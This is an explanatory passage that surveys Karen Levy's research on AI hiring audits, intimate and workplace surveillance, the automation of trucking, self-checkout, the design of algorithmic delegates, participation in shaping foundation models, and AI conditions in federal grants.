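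*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) analysed decisions by pymetrics, one of the 18 vendors, on about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, reports that the researchers came from Stanford, Chapman and Northeastern universities. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.62 per cent of positions, which received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications, even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model. A likely reason, suggested in the earlier paper, is that a model that passes on the sample used to test it may fail on the people who actually apply.

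An audit that pools all of a vendor's jobs can miss disparities within one kind of job, as HR Brew explains. For example, a tool might pass 60 per cent of Black applicants for warehouse jobs and 30 per cent for finance jobs, but 45 per cent of white applicants for both. If each group's applications are split evenly between the two kinds of job, both groups have an overall pass rate of 45 per cent, even though the tool fails the four-fifths rule for finance jobs.

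Hiring technology has also changed since the survey of websites from 2019. *Invisible Filters* (2025) examines cultural bias when large language models, the technology behind chatbots, evaluate candidates. The survey can't show how these newer tools behave, but its questions about validation and disclosure still apply to them.

The four-fifths rule may not last. It comes from guidelines that federal agencies issued in 1978, and Levy and her co-authors wanted the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to clarify how they applied to software. The agency instead plans to rescind them. Its agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, notes that the agenda is a statement of intent and does not change the law. The agency also cannot rewrite Title VII, and it acknowledges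 that its power to make legislative regulations under that statute covers only procedure, record-keeping and reporting. But vendors built their fairness checks around the rule, and some may test less carefully without it.

Levy has since made the broader point that fixing a screening tool does not remove bias elsewhere in employment. A company that chooses its interviewees fairly can still pay or promote them unfairly. The effect on hiring may also be small. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025) studied nearly 800,000 applications to technology firms and found that shortlists with equal numbers of men and women did not necessarily lead to more diverse hires. Diversity could fail to improve even when managers were unbiased, especially if they used criteria similar to the software's, because they would then tend to reject the people the software had ranked low before it balanced the list.

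### Surveillance between partners and relatives

Levy also studies intimate surveillance, or monitoring between partners, relatives or friends, which usually involves people without the backing of a company or personnel department. *A Stalker's Paradise* (2018), which she co-wrote with Freed, Palmer and others, is the most detailed of these studies and deals with technology in relationships where one partner abuses the other.

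The researchers worked with New York City's office for combating domestic violence. They held 11 focus groups with 39 survivors, eight in English and three in Spanish, and interviewed 50 professionals who helped survivors, including social workers, lawyers and police officers. To protect the survivors, the researchers did not ask them to sign consent forms, and an experienced case worker was always available. The team sorted about 1,000 pages of transcripts by theme.

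All the survivors were women, most had left the abusive relationship, and the researchers recruited them through centres that were already helping them. The study therefore can't estimate how common such abuse is, and people who have never sought help may have different experiences. It does show a serious gap in how engineers think about security. They often prepare for a skilled stranger who has to break into a system, but the abusers that participants described generally needed little technical skill. Many used a device or account through its normal screens, so the software had no obvious way to identify them as attackers.

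*Privacy threats in intimate relationships* (Levy and Schneier, 2020), which Levy wrote with the Harvard security specialist Bruce Schneier, extended the argument to parents and children, elderly relatives, paid carers and friends. The article is a conceptual review of existing research. Levy and Schneier cite a review of 40 academic analyses of smart-home security that covered 29 kinds of attacker but almost entirely overlooked domestic abusers. Schneier (2020) wrote in *New Research*, a blog post about the article, that the subject had received "much too little attention" from security specialists.

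Ordinary protections fail at home partly because security questions rely on facts that strangers don't know but a husband or sister probably does. Many systems also assume that an attacker is somewhere else and will give up if an attack takes too much effort. Schneier recalls that as a child he opened a combination lock at home by trying every number in turn. Its 10,000 combinations might have deterred a burglar, but he had unlimited access and plenty of time.

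Advocates sometimes advise a victim of an abusive partner not to cut off the partner's access immediately, although the usual advice after a security breach is to change the password and shut the intruder out. A sudden loss of access can alert the abuser and lead to worse violence.

The problem is harder in caregiving, because some monitoring is reasonable. Parents have a duty to look after young children, and a relative with dementia may need supervision. But the person who consents on someone else's behalf may also be the one invading their privacy. Levy and Schneier found that most state laws on cameras in nursing homes made no allowance for disagreement between residents and their families. In one study they cite, adult children liked tracking technology more than their elderly mothers did, and usually thought they could talk their mothers into it.

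Levy and Schneier recommend that designers stop treating a household as a single user. People who share an account could have separate private profiles, and systems could periodically remind them what they are sharing, since couples separate and children grow up. Levy and Schneier praise an app for parents of new drivers that showed only which city a teenager was in and stopped working after 100 hours of use. It gave parents some reassurance without letting them track the child indefinitely.

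Levy and Schneier also want people to know when someone is monitoring them, and to be able to change their privacy settings without alerting anyone else. These aims fit together well when one adult is watching another, but they are harder to apply to a parent and a 13-year-old, because a setting that lets an abused partner quietly stop sharing her location would let the child do the same. They accept that designers will have to make such trade-offs, and leave open how far the law should hold companies responsible when customers misuse their products.

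## AI, automation and her current research

Levy's work on artificial intelligence began with a forecast that AI would soon put truck drivers out of work. In 2013 the economist Carl Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne estimated that about 47 per cent of American jobs were at risk of automation within 20 years, and that truck driving had a 79 per cent chance of being automated. In *RoboTruckers*, a draft chapter of *Data Driven*, Levy (2021) accepted that drivers could lose their jobs, but thought the forecasts drew attention away from a second threat that drivers already faced.

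### Two threats to truckers

Levy calls the second threat "compelled hybridization", meaning AI systems that monitor a driver's body and try to correct it. One product is a baseball cap that reads brainwaves for signs of tiredness, and another is a pair of glasses that calculates a fatigue score from the wearer's blinks. Some cameras track a driver's eyelids and, if the eyes close for too long, sound an alarm, shake the seat and send a video to the boss. Levy expects these products to spread as ELDs did, with firms buying them for safety and then using the data to set bonuses or investigate accidents. One carrier's safety director told the trade press that he expected insurers to require fatigue monitoring before the government did.

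She gives this threat more weight partly because drivers already faced it, while few had encountered a driverless truck. She also expected automation to arrive gradually, on "a slope, not a cliff". Truckers also inspect their vehicles, secure loads, make repairs and deal with customers, which are harder to automate than motorway driving. If most drivers will keep working for years, the quality of their jobs matters as well as the number of jobs.

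Levy also argues that automation can increase surveillance. A vehicle that drives itself most of the time may still need a person to take over within a fraction of a second, and people are bad at watching for rare events. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and press a button whenever it jumped further than usual. After half an hour they were 10 to 15 per cent less likely to notice a jump. Carmakers deal with this problem by monitoring the driver. General Motors' hands-free system, for example, uses a camera to check the driver's head and eyes.

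The chapter is stronger on what the products do than on how many truckers use them or whether they prevent crashes. If an alarm wakes a driver in time, the benefit is large, and Levy accepts that some monitoring may be necessary. She also sees a difficult trade-off if fatigue monitors one day replace the hours-of-service rules, which set the same limits for everyone however tired they are. A well-rested driver could keep going, but an employer or the government would hold intimate data about the driver's body.

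### Driverless trucks in 2026

In 2023 Levy told Mechanical Dolphin that start-ups liked to suggest autonomous trucks would be on the road by 2026, while trucking managers who made technology decisions had talked in terms of forty years at a meeting she attended. The start-ups were closer, as Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, already carries commercial freight without drivers and is expanding, Lockridge (2026) reported in July in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*. Volvo and its partners have also launched a service in Texas, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026).

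Driverless trucking is still small in scale. Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, put Aurora's total at 440,000 miles by June. If a long-haul truck covers about 100,000 miles a year, four or five trucks could drive that distance in a year. In October Herger (2026), in *Aurora Driverless Tractor Trailer on I-45*, still called driverless trucks on public roads "a rarity". But the carrier Hirschbach has agreed to buy 500 trucks with Aurora's system. Aurora's manufacturing partner aims to reach a production rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026).

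One of Levy's reasons for doubt has weakened. She said in 2023 that a firm had no real reason to buy a self-driving truck if it still had to pay someone to sit in it. Aurora's earlier trucks carried a safety observer. According to 中财网's *Aurora二代无人驾驶硬件移除安全员加速规模商用* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, the new trucks can run without one and serve ten routes across the southern United States, but the truck makers PACCAR and Volvo had not yet approved operation without an observer.

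Whether drivers lose their jobs gradually or suddenly depends mostly on how fast production of driverless trucks grows. A driverless truck doesn't have to sleep, so it might do the work of two drivers. In that case, adding 1,000 trucks a year would reduce the number of drivers needed by 2,000 annually, or 0.1 per cent of the roughly two million long-haul drivers. If production instead started at 1,000 and doubled every year, the total would pass a million trucks in the tenth year, enough to do all of the drivers' work. Law and politics could slow the change, as Levy expected. California has issued its first permits for testing autonomous trucks to Aurora and its competitor Kodiak, but Popa (2026) reports in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that the Teamsters union had sued days earlier to have the rules repealed.

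Levy was too pessimistic about the prospects for an arrangement in which driverless trucks cover the motorways and local drivers handle each end of the trip. She thought it could improve the job, since drivers would go home every night, but when Uber closed its self-driving truck division in 2018, she saw no serious hope of it happening soon. Developers are now concentrating on motorways, which makes her main objection more pressing. She argued that unless firms stopped paying by the mile, driverless trucks would do most of the paid work and local drivers would be left with the traffic and the loading docks.

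In a September 2025 talk, Levy still argued that truckers do not experience automation "solely or even primarily" as displacement, according to the Munk School's *RoboTruckers* (2025). Her claim remains a fair description of most drivers' working lives but is less reliable as a forecast. The link she draws between automation and surveillance is also weaker for trucks with no one on board.

### Self-checkout and the work it moves

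In *Pseudo-Automation*, Moradi, Levy and Cheyre (2024) argued that self-checkout, an older technology that seems to replace workers, mostly hands the cashier's tasks to the customer. They use "pseudo-automation" for technology that people present as replacing labour but that moves it to someone else.

Suppose 60 shoppers arrive in an hour and a cashier needs two minutes for each. The shop needs 120 minutes of paid work, or two cashiers. If the shoppers scan their own goods and take three minutes each, they do 180 minutes of unpaid work while the shop pays one attendant for an hour. This halves the shop's wage bill but doubles the total work to 240 minutes. These figures are invented, and a real shop would also pay for the machines and any extra theft.

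The researchers wanted to know what happened to the cashiers who remained. They interviewed 22 current and former cashiers in 15 states, all of whom had worked with self-checkout for at least a year. They recruited the first ten through a workers' rights organisation and an online forum for retail workers. Because those cashiers might be unusually hostile to management, they recruited the other 12 through a Facebook advertisement. They noticed no meaningful differences between the two groups.

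Cashiers described three changes to their work:

- An attendant had to deal with several customers at once, which could mean long dull spells and then a rush.
- Conversations at self-checkout usually began with a problem, such as a machine that had frozen or an item that the customer had not scanned.
- Staffed tills became more tiring because shoppers with small orders went to the machines and those with full trolleys did not.

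Attendants also had to police the people they were serving. One cashier described two customers who had verbally abused her that day after she asked about unpaid items. To avoid confrontations, some cashiers blamed the machine. At one shop, staff would run after people who had left without paying and tell them that their card had not gone through. Others offered a suspected thief so much help that stealing became awkward. Moradi and colleagues suggest that more accurate machines could make the job harder, because cashiers would lose a believable excuse. This is a guess, since they had no interviews about such machines. However, Levy had seen truckers and inspectors get along better when both could blame a confusing ELD.

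All but two interviewees still worked as cashiers, so the study offers little evidence about those who lost their jobs. But some paid work clearly disappeared. When an employee retired from a small shop on a military base, the manager asked for a replacement. His general manager installed a self-checkout machine instead and joked that it was the "third employee".

### Which decisions to hand to a machine

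In *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) studied how to design an AI delegate when users choose which tasks to give it and the user and the machine have different information. They define a delegate as an AI system, such as a flight-booking agent, that acts for a person who does not review its decision.

In their model, each situation has one correct action, expressed as a number, and the loss is the square of the distance from it. The person cannot tell some situations apart, and the model groups these into a category. For each category the person compares their own average loss with the machine's and gives the decision to whichever does better. The average loss for the team is

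L = Σ P(C) × min[H(C), M(C)]

where P(C) is how often category C comes up, and H(C) and M(C) are the average losses of the human and the machine in that category.

In an invented example, a traveller wants to set the highest price worth paying for a flight. Half of the trips are personal and half are for business, and fares are high half the time. The traveller knows the kind of trip but not the state of the market, and the agent has only market data.

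| Trip | Correct limit when fares are high | Correct limit when fares are low | Traveller's best choice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | $300 | $100 | $200 |
| Business | $500 | $500 | $500 |

On personal trips the traveller is always off by $100, a loss of 10,000. On business trips the loss is zero. An agent built to do as well as possible across all trips would choose the averages, $400 when fares are high and $300 when they are low. Its average loss on personal trips would be 25,000, so the traveller would never use it. The team's loss would be 5,000, the same as without the agent.

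A designer who ignored business trips would set the agent's limits at $300 and $100. The traveller would then use the agent for every personal trip and book business trips without it, and the team's loss would fall to zero. In a larger example by Greenwood and colleagues, with 16 situations, the same approach cuts the average loss from 54.5 to about 5.3.

The hard part is deciding which categories to leave to the person. With 20 categories there are more than a million possible combinations, and the researchers proved that the general problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. They found efficient methods for some simpler cases. A designer could also watch where people use an agent, retrain it for those uses and repeat. This often worked well in simulations, but it can get stuck on a design that is not the best.

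Specialised agents can lead to larger losses when people misjudge them. If the traveller in the example used the second agent for a business trip by mistake, the average loss would be 100,000, four times as high as with the first agent. The basic model assumes that people know which categories the machine handles better. It also has only one measure of loss, so it can't represent a decision that helps the user and harms somebody else, the kind of conflict Levy studies in most of her other work.

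### Who gets a say in general-purpose AI

Many delegates now run on foundation models, large AI models trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (2024), by Suresh, Tseng and colleagues including Levy, examines how the people such a model affects could help to shape it, and reviews several existing methods. In one, paid raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model towards the kind that raters prefer. In another, the AI company Anthropic had about 1,000 American adults vote on principles for its model and propose their own. Some developers also invite outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour.

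Most of these methods let people give opinions but left the decisions to the developer. The researchers call this limit the "participatory ceiling" and give two explanations for it. Companies have little incentive to share control with outsiders, and a model meant for every purpose has no particular community of users, so participants have to discuss abstract values. A teacher, for example, can say much more about the risks of a tutoring program in her own classroom than about whether an AI model should be "respectful".

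They propose adding a layer, which they call the subfloor, between the general model and each product. In healthcare, for example, patient groups could pool recordings of different accents and dialects, use them to improve a shared speech recognition model, and test it for errors that would harm their members. A hospital that wanted software to write up patients' appointments could start from that model. Local patients and staff would then decide whether to use it, and could add checks for their own needs.

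This seems more practical than asking the public to govern a model with no defined use, and clinics wouldn't each have to repeat the same tests. But the examples are hypothetical. Patient groups would need money and technical staff, and their version would still inherit faults from the underlying model. The plan gives people more power over whether and how an institution uses AI than over what the largest developers build.

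### Federal grants as AI policy

Governments can also influence how institutions use AI by attaching conditions to funding. In 2023 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) gave public housing authorities grants for security cameras to reduce crime. Some authorities used the cameras to track tenants with facial recognition or to find lease violations that could justify evictions. HUD said they had broken no rules, since the terms of the grant did not forbid these uses. It later banned automated surveillance in future grants.

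In *One Bad NOFO?*, Bateyko and Levy (2025) investigated how often agencies set such terms in advance. A NOFO, or notice of funding opportunity, describes a grant's purpose and conditions to applicants. They collected 40,514 notices from 2009 to 2024, leaving out defence and intelligence agencies, and searched them for phrases such as "machine learning". After reading the 633 matches, they kept 407 that funded AI or encouraged its use. Of these, 25 concerned areas where AI could affect people's rights, such as policing, education and healthcare.

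Only nine of the 407 notices, about 2 per cent, set rules or judging criteria specifically for AI. The Library of Congress barred grantees from using generative AI to make teaching materials, and a programme at the Environmental Protection Agency refused to fund "black box concepts" such as machine learning. A 2018 Justice Department grant for tools against human trafficking required grantees to hand over prototypes for outside auditing.

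The true number of AI grants is probably higher, because agencies do not have to upload full notices to the database. Two of the largest research funders, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, are missing. Bateyko and Levy also left out general rules on data that might cover AI, so a grant with no AI condition in its notice may still have had safeguards. Some projects may use AI too little to need special rules. Still, agencies can rarely add missing conditions once funding begins.

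The housing authorities had complied with the grant's terms but defeated its purpose. This resembles the subject of Levy's planned project on loopholes and whether people mean the rules they make, although she did not mention grants when she announced it in 2023.

### Workplace surveillance and AI policy

Levy's project with CIFAR returns to monitoring at work. In *Workplace Surveillance*, a memo from January 2024, Breznitz, Levy and two colleagues called it understandable to fear an "inexorable march" towards more surveillance and worse jobs, but they doubted that it was inevitable. Some monitoring protects workers, and workers have sometimes blocked a system or forced an employer to remove it. The researchers hypothesize that profit and the balance of power at work drive surveillance more than technology does.

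They planned to test this by comparing hotels and other hospitality businesses in Chicago with advanced mining in Ontario and British Columbia. Many hospitality workers are low-paid immigrant women, while the miners are highly skilled, very well paid and in demand. Mining employers often introduced wearable monitors to protect workers' health or help rescuers find them. If miners could stop employers from using monitoring data to judge their productivity and hospitality workers could not, that would support the hypothesis. With only two industries, though, it would be hard to separate the effect of bargaining power from differences in law, danger and the work itself.

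Levy also emphasizes power in her views on AI policy. She told Mechanical Dolphin that thoughtful regulation of technology can be quite useful, including guarantees about how people deal with automated systems, but warned that "we can't let that overshadow substantive economic reform, labour reform". She described technology as "a kind of duct tape" over harder problems, and considers the 25-year debate over electronic logging almost a sideshow compared with pay.

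Levy also sat on the panel that wrote the 2021 report of AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford University. The report gives the panel's joint conclusions, so it is not good evidence of her individual views. Her own work on AI deals mainly with jobs, privacy and power, but that focus does not show what she thinks about catastrophic risks from advanced systems.

Her warning about priorities is plausible, since legislators have limited time and a rule about devices is usually easier to pass than one about wages. It is harder to show that Congress would have reformed truckers' pay if it had never debated ELDs. The two kinds of reform can also overlap. According to the CIFAR memo, French employers must consult a works council, which represents employees, before introducing new surveillance. This rule governs technology but also gives workers some power over their conditions.
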